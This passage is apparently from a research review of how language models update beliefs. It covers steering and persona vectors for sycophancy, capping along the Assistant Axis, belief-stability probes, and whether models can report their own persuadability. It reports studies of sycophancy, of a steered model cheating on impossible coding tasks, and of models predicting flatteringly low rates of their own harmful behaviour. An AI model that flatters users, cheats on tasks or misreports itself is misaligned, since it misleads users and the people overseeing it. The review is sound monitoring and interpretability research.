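| 64 | 2 (88%) | 4 (98%) |

The model switches its answer at 36 examples without steering and at 16 with it. The log-odds change smoothly throughout, but the probability changes fastest near the switching point. The same amount of steering raises the probability by 10 percentage points when there are 4 examples and by 38 when there are 16 or 36. A model can therefore seem to become much more persuadable when it has only moved closer to the point where its answer changes.

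The predicted switching points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. The formula fitted the overall behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B as well as it fitted the 8B model's (a correlation of 0.98), although the larger model needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The fit was looser (0.87) for traits the model readily expressed anyway, such as an interest in science. The formula breaks down at extreme steering strengths, where the answers drifted towards 50% regardless of the number of examples.

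Under this formula, a steered belief has no fixed weight. In the illustration, steering has the same effect as adding 12 examples when the prompt already has 4, but 28 when it has 36. Bigelow and colleagues also didn't measure weight in the sense used for the coin. All their examples supported the same persona, so their experiments show how agreeing evidence adds up, but not how much contrary evidence it would take to undo a belief.

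*Same Answer, Different Future* tested constant steering against new tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering shifted the log-odds by a constant amount that evidence did not remove, as the formula predicts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew as more tosses arrived. In Qwen3-8B, steering left the current continuation unchanged but reduced the slope of the response to sixteen new tosses from 0.67 to 0.10.

Of these experiments, the Qwen3-8B result comes closest to turning down a model's responsiveness, but it is weak evidence that the steering really controls responsiveness. After the new tosses arrived, the steering also shifted the log-odds by 1.0 to 2.3, and probabilities have less room to move when they are far from 50%. Steering in the opposite direction failed the researchers' check that the model was still processing text normally.

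### When the data suddenly change

The coin experiments track beliefs mainly through the models' answers. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) examines a model's activations while its belief is changing. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the probabilities the model assigned to the next number closely matched the distribution's average and spread.

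When the researchers varied the average and plotted the model's activations, the points formed a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Varying the spread produced a second curve. A continuous shape like this is called a manifold, and each point on it corresponds to a different belief about the distribution the numbers come from.

The researchers then switched the source without warning after 1,000 numbers. Before the switch, the numbers had an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Afterward, the average was 700. The average of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value. Their spread widened at first, consistent with greater uncertainty, and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations followed a matching path from the region for the old distribution to the region for the new one.

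An ideal observer who assumed that the source never changes would adjust much more slowly. After 300 new numbers, this observer would still combine all 1,300 and predict an average of 392, with a standard deviation of 196. The model therefore gave the 1,000 old numbers far less weight than this observer would. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since an observer who knew that sources can change would also discount old data after such a jump.

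The model's predictions don't directly show how much evidence stands behind a belief here either. A wide prediction can mean that the model is sure the numbers vary a lot, or that it is unsure of their average. The next few numbers would affect these two beliefs differently.

When the numbers alternated between two averages over ten blocks of 1,000, the model adapted faster with each switch. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that it had begun to learn the larger pattern. If so, its readiness to update would depend on experience within the prompt, as one would expect of a second-order disposition. But because the same two averages kept returning, the model might only have been recognising a distribution it had already seen. Using a new average after each switch would distinguish between these explanations.

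The curved shape also makes steering less precise. Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line from those for an average of 300 towards those for 700. When the predictions reached an average of 500, their spread was much too wide, because the straight path had left the curve. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value. A direction meant to change only one aspect of a belief can therefore change another. If weight also lies on a curve, subtracting one average from another could miss it, which is one reason not to treat the failure of the weight direction as final.

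Models also update beliefs about ordinary text, which is less tidy than numbers, and probes can read these beliefs. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B after each sentence of a story how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes on activations from the story alone predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering along a probe's direction at one layer had little effect because later layers corrected for it, but steering seven layers together shifted the ratings. Steering along difference-in-means directions shifted them even at a single layer. These experiments show how the model's beliefs change during a story, but they don't measure how much contrary evidence each belief could withstand.

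### Transformers that do keep count

The way attention works may explain why models often keep a proportion but lose the number of observations behind it. An attention head's weights across tokens add up to one, so its output is a weighted average of the information at those tokens. The average is the same for 8 coin tosses with 75% heads as for 64 tosses with 75% heads.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that, in small networks with one working attention layer, the internal belief reflected which way the evidence pointed but not how much of it there was. When two tokens supplied evidence, each had about 0.55 times the effect it had alone, so together they had little more effect than one.

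A network can recover the number if it represents the length of the sequence separately. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) sketches how this could work for coin tosses. Attention averages the outcomes, other features track how many tosses there have been, and an MLP combines the two.

Some small transformers represent both a belief and the amount of evidence behind it. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained networks on walks across a grid. After the attention step, linear probes could read the walker's position divided by the number of steps taken, and also the logarithm of the number of steps. Together, these are enough to predict the whole rest of the walk, which takes more information than predicting only the next step. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) trained small transformers on data from simple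 distributions and decoded the average and variance of an ideal observer's belief from them. That variance shrinks as evidence accumulates, so it approximately indicates how much evidence is behind the belief.

So a transformer can represent how much evidence it has. The small networks may do so because they were trained on tasks where the amount of evidence affects what comes next, while ordinary text seldom requires an exact count. Decoding the number of steps from a network doesn't show that the network uses that number to determine how far to update, and the weight direction in the larger models failed on this point.

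Beliefs that a model learned in training are harder to explain by re-reading. When a model names the capital of Australia, the prompt contains no evidence to re-read, so if the model holds some such beliefs more firmly than others, the difference must come from its parameters. *Same Answer, Different Future* suggests a test that nobody has yet run. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of a model to make the same prediction, training one on many individual outcomes and the other directly on the probability. They would then check whether contrary evidence moves both copies equally far.

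## Do personality directions capture openness or stubbornness?

The coin experiments suggest that some models work out how firmly to hold a belief from the text in their context. A character trait would make a model easier or harder to persuade whatever the evidence. Researchers have found directions for many character traits, including some that sound related to persuadability, such as openness, rigidity and scepticism.

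### From a trait description to a direction

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to build one. A researcher names a trait, such as sycophancy, and describes it. Software then writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and the model responds to both. The vector is the average activation in responses that show the trait minus the average in responses that don't. Flattering responses use different words from frank ones, so a sycophancy vector may reflect writing style as well as any tendency to change answers.

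Anthropic tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the sycophancy vector made the models flatter the user. To test monitoring, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging to encouraging sycophancy, and the vector's activity before a reply predicted how sycophantic the reply would be. The prompts produced these differences, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the vector would detect a model gradually giving in to a user.

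Subtracting the vector while a model ran reversed sycophancy caused by fine-tuning, but it also lowered the model's general ability. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better. The weights then had to change less to fit the sycophantic examples, and the model lost little or no general ability.

The vector could also identify training conversations that would make a model more sycophantic, including some that another language model had missed. Some of these were requests for romantic or sexual role-play. Users making such requests aren't disputing an answer, so the vector seems to reflect a broad tendency to go along with the user.

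### Rigidity and openness in a map of 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A language model scored how strongly each response expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. With B as the average score before steering and Δ as the average gain at the strongest setting, they sorted the traits into three classes:

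natural: B ≥ 70 and Δ ≤ 10

steerable: B < 70 and Δ ≥ 10

intractable: B < 70 and Δ ≤ 10, or no usable examples of the trait

The traits closest to persuadability fell into the first two classes.

| Trait | Description of a high score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Defers to the user's views regardless of evidence | Steerable in both models |
| Protocol-rigid | Follows a script and treats nuance as noise | One of the five most steerable in Qwen3-8B |
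| Epistemic humility | Expresses calibrated uncertainty and corrects itself readily | Natural in both |
| Adaptable | Changes plans as conditions change and absorbs feedback | Natural in both |

Both models score as humble and adaptable by default, and steering can make them score as more sycophantic or, at least in Qwen, more rigid. The test questions show that these scores measure the style of a reply rather than whether a model is open to changing its answer. In one question for epistemic humility, a user who has felt low for months asks whether this is depression, and a model can score highly by sounding suitably uncertain. In one for protocol-rigidity, a user says that everything is falling apart and asks for help, and a rigid model responds with a checklist. The model has no earlier answer to defend or abandon in either case.

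Openness also differs from persuadability, because a person can love unusual ideas and still refuse to give up a favourite one. Zeng and colleagues define openness as curiosity, imagination and a willingness to entertain new ideas, following the "Big Five" model of human personality. *PERSONA* (2026), which also builds vectors for the Big Five, contrasts a taste for novelty and abstract thinking with a preference for routine and proven methods.

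Traits in the "natural" class already score above 70, which leaves steering little room to raise them. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer in the opposite direction, so their results don't show whether subtracting the humility vector would make a model dogmatic. They also did not compare the gains with those from random vectors.

Persona vectors also don't always work independently. Zeng and colleagues added pairs of vectors to Qwen3-8B at full strength and found that in 40 of 171 pairs, including sycophancy and evil, both traits scored over 20 points lower than when each vector was added alone. A developer who combined a vector for resisting pressure with one for welcoming evidence therefore couldn't assume that each would keep its effect.

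### Sceptics, judges and devil's advocates

A control for persuadability might be easier to find in characters whose job is to examine claims. A good judge, for example, resists bad arguments but accepts sound ones. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vectors for such characters reduce sycophancy, although the vectors weren't built for that purpose.

The vectors came from a library that Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) released with *The Assistant Axis*. To build it, they had models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, and kept the responses in which the model took on the role. Each vector in this study is the model's average activation in a role minus its average when responding as its usual self. Kelkar and colleagues compared the vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with a targeted vector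 built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

The researchers tested the vectors on 300 philosophical questions. In each prompt, the user stated an opinion, and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. They asked every question with the answers in both orders, because Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias towards option A. They set the strength of each vector on half the questions and tested it on the other half, and repeated this with three different splits. Between splits, they reused some questions, so 12% to 15% of the test questions had also been used to set the strengths in another split. The table shows the change in the log-odds of the answer that matched the user's opinion, and the percentage-point change in how often the model chose that answer.

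| Vector | Gemma 2 27B, log-odds | Gemma, rate | Qwen3-32B, log-odds | Qwen, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, at the roles' strength | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |
| Random, at the targeted vector's strength | −0.22 | −0.5 | −1.10 | −5.3 |

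On average, the roles had 68% of the targeted vector's effect on log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The pattern reversed for rates, where the roles did slightly better than the targeted vector in Gemma (9.2 points against 8.9) and clearly worse in Qwen (13.0 against 20.9).

Part of the effect in Qwen is unrelated to sceptical characters. Random vectors shifted log-odds by about two fifths as much as the roles did on average, and by more than half as much as the targeted vector did. But they changed far fewer of Qwen's choices, and in Gemma they had little effect on either log-odds or choices.

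Another possibility is that playing any character makes a model less agreeable. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, prompted 13 small models to play 275 characters and presented them with 4,950 opinions. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more, with a correlation of up to 0.87, though in gpt-oss-20b they agreed less (−0.48). But in the same nine models, the average character agreed less than the model did without a character. Llama-3.1-8B's average agreement score, for example, fell from 0.36 to 0.05.

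Kelkar and colleagues also tested three accommodating roles: Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator. In Gemma, these changed the log-odds by between −0.05 and +0.10, so moving the model away from its usual character doesn't explain the critical roles' effect there. The Qwen comparison is less useful because Qwen already sided with the user 84% of the time, leaving little room for an increase, and the Pacifist vector made it repeat itself endlessly.

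The weak effect of the accommodating roles also counts against a single scale from rigid to persuadable. If critical characters lie at the rigid end, accommodating ones should lie at the persuadable end and make the model agree more. A role's name also doesn't reliably predict what its vector does. Adding the vectors for two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced agreement in Gemma, while subtracting them reduced it in Qwen.

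The role vectors were also nearly orthogonal to the targeted vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17, so the roles didn't reduce sycophancy simply by reproducing the targeted direction. They may still have acted through the same later components, because different directions can affect the same attention heads.

### Did the critical roles leave good judgement intact?

A general character, built without examples of sycophancy, made two models side with users less often. This is the closest the persona research comes to showing a selective, trait-like control. For the control to be selective, the models would also have to keep agreeing with users who are right.

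To test this, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. Qwen answered all 16 correctly with the Skeptic vector, the Judge vector, the targeted vector and no steering, so the test shows no advantage for the roles. With Devil's Advocate, 13 answers were correct and three were unclear. An earlier keyword-based scoring method had given the Judge vector 14 out of 16 and the targeted vector 9, but it had counted a reply agreeing that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. This difference disappeared when an AI reviewer read the replies, although most of the saved replies were cut off at 500 characters.

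Testing a model on sixteen easy claims can show whether it contradicts everything, but not much else. Buchan found that the side effects of steering can also depend on how prompts are phrased. In Llama-3-8B, steering against sycophancy reduced agreement with well-established facts by 3% under casual prompts and by 30% under neutral ones, even though the neutral prompts produced almost no sycophancy before steering.

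More importantly, Qwen had already learned the facts, so the user had nothing to correct, as in Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests of genuine agreement. The philosophical questions don't test correction either, because each prompt contained one opinion at one strength and the model had given no earlier answer. Every prompt also included the user's opinion, so the log-odds combine the effect of that opinion with the model's own preference. A vector that changed the model's philosophical views could therefore produce the same result as one that made it less responsive to users.

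### Does staying in character mean resisting arguments?

The default character of a chat model is a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues measured how close a model is to this character with a direction they call the Assistant Axis:

v = (average activation as the usual assistant) − (average activation across all fully played roles)

They built it for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to fully adopt a role. For example, when Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant end made the models give fewer harmful replies when a prompt told them to play a character who would comply.

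Models also left their usual character without being told to. They stayed close to it in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which acts only when the value along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the current value is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the value to 5. If the value is above 5, nothing changes. Applying this cap at several layers cut harmful replies to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

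Drift and persuasion occurred together in one simulated conversation. A user kept insisting that Qwen was more than a pattern-matcher. Qwen hedged at first, but its position on the axis fell as the user pushed back, and it eventually assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. With capping, it continued to hedge. However, the claim was about Qwen itself, so accepting it meant giving up the usual character. A model can accept a false claim about something else, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and apologise while still behaving like a typical assistant.

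Roles far from the Assistant can also be stubborn. "Zealot" is among the roles least similar to the Assistant in Gemma and Llama, yet a model playing a zealot should be very hard to argue with. The trait "flexible" lies towards the Assistant end in Qwen. Lu and colleagues also steered base models, which have had no training as assistants, towards the Assistant end and had them complete the phrase "I would describe myself as". Gemma then used fewer words from a group that included "stubborn", while Llama used fewer from a group that included "open-minded". If the direction measured rigidity, steering towards the same end should not have reduced both groups of words.

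Kelkar and colleagues report the only direct measurements of how the axis affects agreement. Adding the axis lowered the log-odds of the user's opinion by 0.38 in Gemma and by 2.41 in Qwen, more than any vector in the table above did. Yet adding the Skeptic vector, which points away from the usual character and towards a role, also lowered agreement in Qwen. Random vectors had large effects too, so both interventions may have lowered agreement simply by disturbing the model.

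A model's position on the axis doesn't behave much like a persistent setting either. The content of a user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. That message partly reflects the earlier conversation, but the model's position still seems to be set largely anew with each reply. Resistance to drift is itself a second-order disposition because it governs whether a model's whole manner changes, but nobody has shown that it governs how much an argument changes the model's answers.

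### Warm emotions and agreement

Emotion may also influence how readily a model yields. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on stories it had written about characters experiencing each one. These vectors affect behaviour. For example, adding the desperation vector made the model more likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks. The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to what the model is writing at that moment, rather than a lasting mood.

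*The Geometry of Yes* describes the full study's finding that vectors for positive emotions such as happy, loving and calm were linked to sycophantic behaviour, and that suppressing them made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. The post also tests Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B on prompts about delusions, bad business ideas, faulty code and similar claims. Steering towards a mixture of happy, loving and proud made both models more sycophantic. Steering away from this mixture made Qwen harsher, but not Gemma.

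One explanation is that happy characters also want approval. To test this, the researchers built a second direction from approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing. Adding it raised sycophancy from about 20% to 80% in Qwen and from about 17% to 62% in Gemma. After they removed the part it shared with the positive emotions, adding more of what remained reduced sycophancy. When they removed the shared part from the positive emotions instead, those emotions still increased sycophancy.

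*The Geometry of Yes* concludes that approval-seeking isn't the cause. That conclusion depends on the subtraction, which treats whatever happiness and people-pleasing have in common as positive emotion, even if the common part is a wish to please. The remaining direction also does little to reduce sycophancy, at least in Qwen, where the reported rate of about 18% is barely below the unsteered rate.

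In a second version of the Qwen test, the user repeated the claim with some frustration and accused the model of being closed-minded, without offering new evidence. Qwen was more sycophantic in this version, and steering had much the same effects. This version is closer to persuasion than most persona experiments. But the score measures whether a reply validates the claim, not whether the model has changed its previous answer, and the user doesn't make a good argument in any version.

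### Sounding open-minded and changing one's mind

Bilgin and colleagues measured belief change most directly among these studies of character, but they used prompts rather than directions. Their agents changed their beliefs more often when told to be more open-minded. The agents also took a standard personality questionnaire, but their scores didn't always rise with the instructed level of open-mindedness. Llama-3.3 and GPT-4o-mini scored highest at the third or fourth of the five levels. At the top two levels, Phi-4 changed its beliefs more often than Llama, although their questionnaire scores had suggested the opposite. The study also relied on the agents' own reports to measure belief change.

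The recipe for persona vectors could produce a better candidate if it compared conversations in which a model changed its answer after a real argument with ones in which it kept its answer. The capitulation directions came from similar conversations, but with bare objections instead of arguments. Both sets would need similar accuracy, initial confidence and amounts of apology. A slope test could then show whether the vector makes a model change its answers more readily or only sound more willing to.

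## Can internal readings predict which beliefs will give way?

A vector for a character trait describes a model in general, but a developer monitoring a model may only need a warning that it is about to give up a particular answer. Activations from before a challenge can provide a useful warning if they predict how the model will respond. Most of the readings in earlier sections were taken too late for this. For example, Aamir and Bin Adil read their capitulation directions only after the user had objected. Anthropic's sycophancy vector gave a signal before the reply, but mainly for differences that system prompts had produced.

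An early reading also has to predict better than a much simpler measure, the probability the model gives its own answer, because models abandon doubtful answers more often than confident ones. Lee made this comparison on multiple-choice questions the models had answered correctly. Lee trained a probe on activations from just before the first answer and combined its score with the answer's probability. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which answers the models would abandon after an objection.

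| Model and reply limit | Answer's probability alone | Probability and probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 0.747 | 0.804 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 0.797 | 0.841 |
| OLMo-2 7B, 256 tokens | 0.754 | 0.806 |

In a fourth run, on OLMo-2 7B with 1,024-token replies, adding the probe did not improve predictions, though there were only 58 abandoned answers to train it on. The probe alone never predicted significantly better than the answer's probability. Overall, activations seem to hold a little information about which answers will give way beyond what that probability provides. The probability does leave some cases unexplained. Even with room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

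### How well other beliefs support a belief

One possible source of this extra information is the way a belief fits with the model's other beliefs. Philosophers often count someone as believing a claim if they give it a high enough probability. Hannes Leitgeb proposed a stricter condition, under which the probability must also stay high when the person supposes any other claim that they don't disbelieve. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turned this condition into a score. For a belief P and a threshold t, its graded stability is:

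γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x)

Here x runs over every other statement in the test set that the model believes or has no view on. Suppose a model gives probability 0.90 to both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", and the threshold is 0.60. Suppose also that the model hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. The table gives invented probabilities for the two beliefs when the model supposes each of the other statements.

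| Supposed statement | Paris is in France | Oslo is in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.91 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.91 | – |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Lima is in Peru | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates (invented places) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Stability | 4/4 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The two beliefs are equally probable, but the one about Oslo is less stable. Under Leitgeb's condition it would simply be unstable, whereas the graded score shows that only one of four suppositions overturns it.

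Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements covered the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and some concerned invented things on which a model should have no view. A probe used the model's activations to estimate the probabilities that each statement was true, false or neither. The statements it classed as true counted as the model's beliefs, and the lowest probability of truth among them was the threshold.

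A second probe estimated Pr(P | x) from the activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P." Its training labels depend only on the truth of the two parts. If x is false, the label is "neither", and otherwise it is the label P has alone. So "Given Oslo is in Sweden, Paris is in France" and "Given Oslo is in Sweden, Oslo is in Norway" are both labeled "neither", although the supposition bears only on the second. If the score captures how beliefs support or undermine each other, that information must come from the model's activations rather than the probe's training. If it doesn't, low stability could mean only that putting extra text before a statement easily disturbs the reading.

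Stability depends partly on probability, because a belief far above the threshold has to change more to drop below it. The probability of a belief predicted 46% of the variation in stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for words (median R² across models, on beliefs left out of the fit). The remaining variation wasn't all noise, since the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability in different models, with median correlations of 0.23 to 0.31. These figures don't show how much stability improves a prediction of what the model will do.

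### Do less stable beliefs move more?

To find out, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. The model judged each statement true or false, and a user then expressed doubt three times without giving a reason, for example by saying "I'm not convinced." With u₀ as the probability of the model's initial judgment and u₁ to u₃ as its probability after each challenge, they measured movement as:

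M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words, or between one and three percentage points per challenge. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely below it in one. The combinations also aren't independent, because all 12 models judged statements from the same three sets.

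This measure of movement doesn't distinguish beliefs that give way from beliefs that fluctuate. A belief that falls from 90% to 80%, 70% and then 60% scores 0.10, and so does one that alternates between 90% and 100%. A less stable belief may therefore fluctuate more without being more likely to give way.

Initial confidence may also explain part of the result. Dies and colleagues matched beliefs on the probe's probability for the statement, not on the model's probability for its first judgment in the conversation. If the less stable beliefs began with less confident judgments, the same change in log-odds would have moved their probabilities further. A test of whether stability predicts the slope would match beliefs on both probabilities and measure the change in log-odds towards the opposite answer.

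Stability is a property of individual beliefs, not of the model as a whole. In the cities set, most models had many very stable beliefs and a few fragile ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) links stability to how familiar a claim is likely to be from training, although it used proxies for familiarity. This explanation does not involve a general tendency to be persuaded.

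A model's average stability score wouldn't measure its persuadability either, because the average depends on which statements the researchers include and how they estimate the conditional probabilities. A different estimator that Dies and colleagues tried ranked beliefs in a broadly similar order but put most scores much closer to 1. If models differed in a general setting for persuadability, one model's beliefs would move further than another's even when stability and initial confidence were the same. The study didn't test this.

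### Probes that recognise persuasion in a transcript

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to recognise three things in a conversation between two other parties: whether the persuasion succeeded, which strategy the persuader used, and the other party's personality. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, roughly 100 for each category.

The probes were tested on two datasets of conversations. In DailyPersuasion, GPT-based agents try to persuade each other, usually over about 10 turns. In PersuasionforGood, one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity, over about 20 turns. The probes' accuracy varied with what they read.

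| Reading | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success, between GPT-based agents | GPT-4's labels | AUROC of 1.0 at the second-last turn, low for most of the conversation |
| Success, between people | Whether the person donated | Best around turns 8 to 12, weaker before and after |
| Strategy | GPT-4.1-Nano's labels | Closer than Llama's own answers on most turns |
| Personality | The person's questionnaire | Mixed, and better than the alternatives only for extraversion |

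The perfect score is less impressive because the agents in DailyPersuasion usually announce their decision in the last one or two turns, so the probe was recognising an outcome already in the text. The probe was also sensitive to tone. In one conversation, its estimated probability of successful persuasion dropped when a person refused to donate, then rose again when they said "Have a nice day!" There is no reliable standard for checking the strategy result, since GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only moderately about strategies (a kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

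The personality readings gave some earlier warning. Very low agreeableness or very high neuroticism on turns 3 to 5 identified many of the people who would not donate, with few false alarms. The opposite readings were poor predictors of who would donate.

All these readings concern the person in the transcript. Llama had no answer of its own to defend, so they don't measure how easily Llama could be persuaded. A model can track whether someone else is being persuaded and still be easy to persuade itself. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, argued with six models, and the same model, Llama-3.2-3B, was the easiest to persuade. Its average robustness score was 3.5 out of 100, and 82.5% of its changes of answer came after the first persuasive message.

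### Does a reading keep its meaning when the character changes?

A monitor trained on a model's usual behaviour must still work when a user has led the model to adopt a different persona. Nobody has tested this for persuadability, but *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tested it for preferences. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, scored each task from those choices, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

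They then applied the probe to the model while it played other characters. The probe's predictions correlated with an evil character's preferences at 0.243, even though those preferences correlated with the ordinary assistant's at −0.146. This suggests that the probe had learned more than what the assistant likes. In a related test on Gemma, the probe scored harmless replies above harmful ones for the assistant and did the reverse for the evil character. A probe trained on another model's encoding of the same text did not show this reversal.

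So the characters represent preferences in partly the same way, and the probe partly tracks the preferences of whichever character is active. But a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Transfer was close to zero in both directions between Qwen's usual assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. A persuadability probe could likewise work well on an ordinary assistant and become almost useless when the model takes on another character.

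The subject of a conversation can also change what a reading means. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed conversations involving role-play to a Gemma model and tracked a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. The direction still separated them for general questions but reversed for questions about the subject under discussion. Belief stability depends on a similar reading of truth, taken from isolated statements. If that reading reverses during a long argument, it will do so on the claims being argued about, which are the ones that most need monitoring.

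### Can a model report how readily it will update?

Asking the model which beliefs will give way would be simpler than reading its activations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether the replies are informative. In one of their nine evaluations, they measured how often each model gave up correct answers after pushback, by academic subject, and compared those rates with various predictions. The table gives the correlation between each prediction and the measured rates, averaged across models.

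| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's actual rates |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.03 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact questions and asked about itself | 0.37 |
| The model, shown the exact questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.43 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.67 |

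Many models predicted that they would never give in. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted a rate of 0% for every subject. Showing a model the questions improved its predictions, but this seems to be because it could better judge which questions cause problems for AI systems in general. Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than smaller models at describing themselves. In evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general.

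One result on pushback was a sign of something more specific. Models' predictions about themselves, made after seeing the questions, still had a correlation of 0.21 with their behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar accounted for the other models' average. However, careful reading of the questions could also produce this correlation.

Models also struggle to predict which considerations will matter to them. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts would depend. They then generated many forecasts of the same event and extracted the questions on which these disagreed. The two lists overlapped less than randomly shuffled lists would have. The mismatch may partly come from differences in how specific the questions were. For one basketball game, a model predicted that free throws might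 be decisive, while its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. Reber and colleagues also didn't check whether settling a disputed question would have changed the forecasts.

Training can produce better reports. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, gave Qwen3-8B exam questions containing a hint such as "Hint: A" and trained it to report whether its answer would change without the hint. The reports in the training data were correct for the original model, and a second part of the training kept the model's behaviour close to the original's. Its behaviour still shifted somewhat, and where the shift made the old report wrong, the trained model's report matched its current behaviour 79% of the time.

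Guo and colleagues then patched activations from one question into another. Patches that had a larger effect on the model's answer also had a larger effect on its report, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two effects. This is good evidence that the report draws on the same computation as the answer. But the model made the report after processing the hint, so the report described its response to a current challenge rather than predicting its response to a future one.

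Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect a model's report to its response to one prompt, because the model produces that response in a single pass through the network. They suggest that a rate of giving in across many situations may not be represented in any single pass, because it exists only as a pattern in how the weights respond to different prompts. When they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to predict the behaviours in the training data, but the gains didn't transfer widely and the training changed the behaviour itself. If their suggestion is right, a model has no stored figure for its own persuadability that it could report or a probe could find.

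Regular questioning could also affect what it is meant to monitor. Huang and colleagues found that asking models to state their confidence during a persuasive conversation made them give in sooner.

### What a useful monitor would need

A probe is worth running only if it detects something the text doesn't already reveal. The probes that Baez and colleagues trained on Gemma barely outperformed a classifier given only the text of the replies. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) made the same comparison on models that reason before answering. The probe was 15.2% ahead on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the text classifier was 8.7% ahead on Falcon-H1R.

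The comparison also depends on the strength of the text baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies, but a fine-tuned language model that read the same text did about as well as the probe. A fair baseline for predicting persuasion would use the question, the model's answer and its probability, and the record of other models on the same subject, which was the best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's tests.

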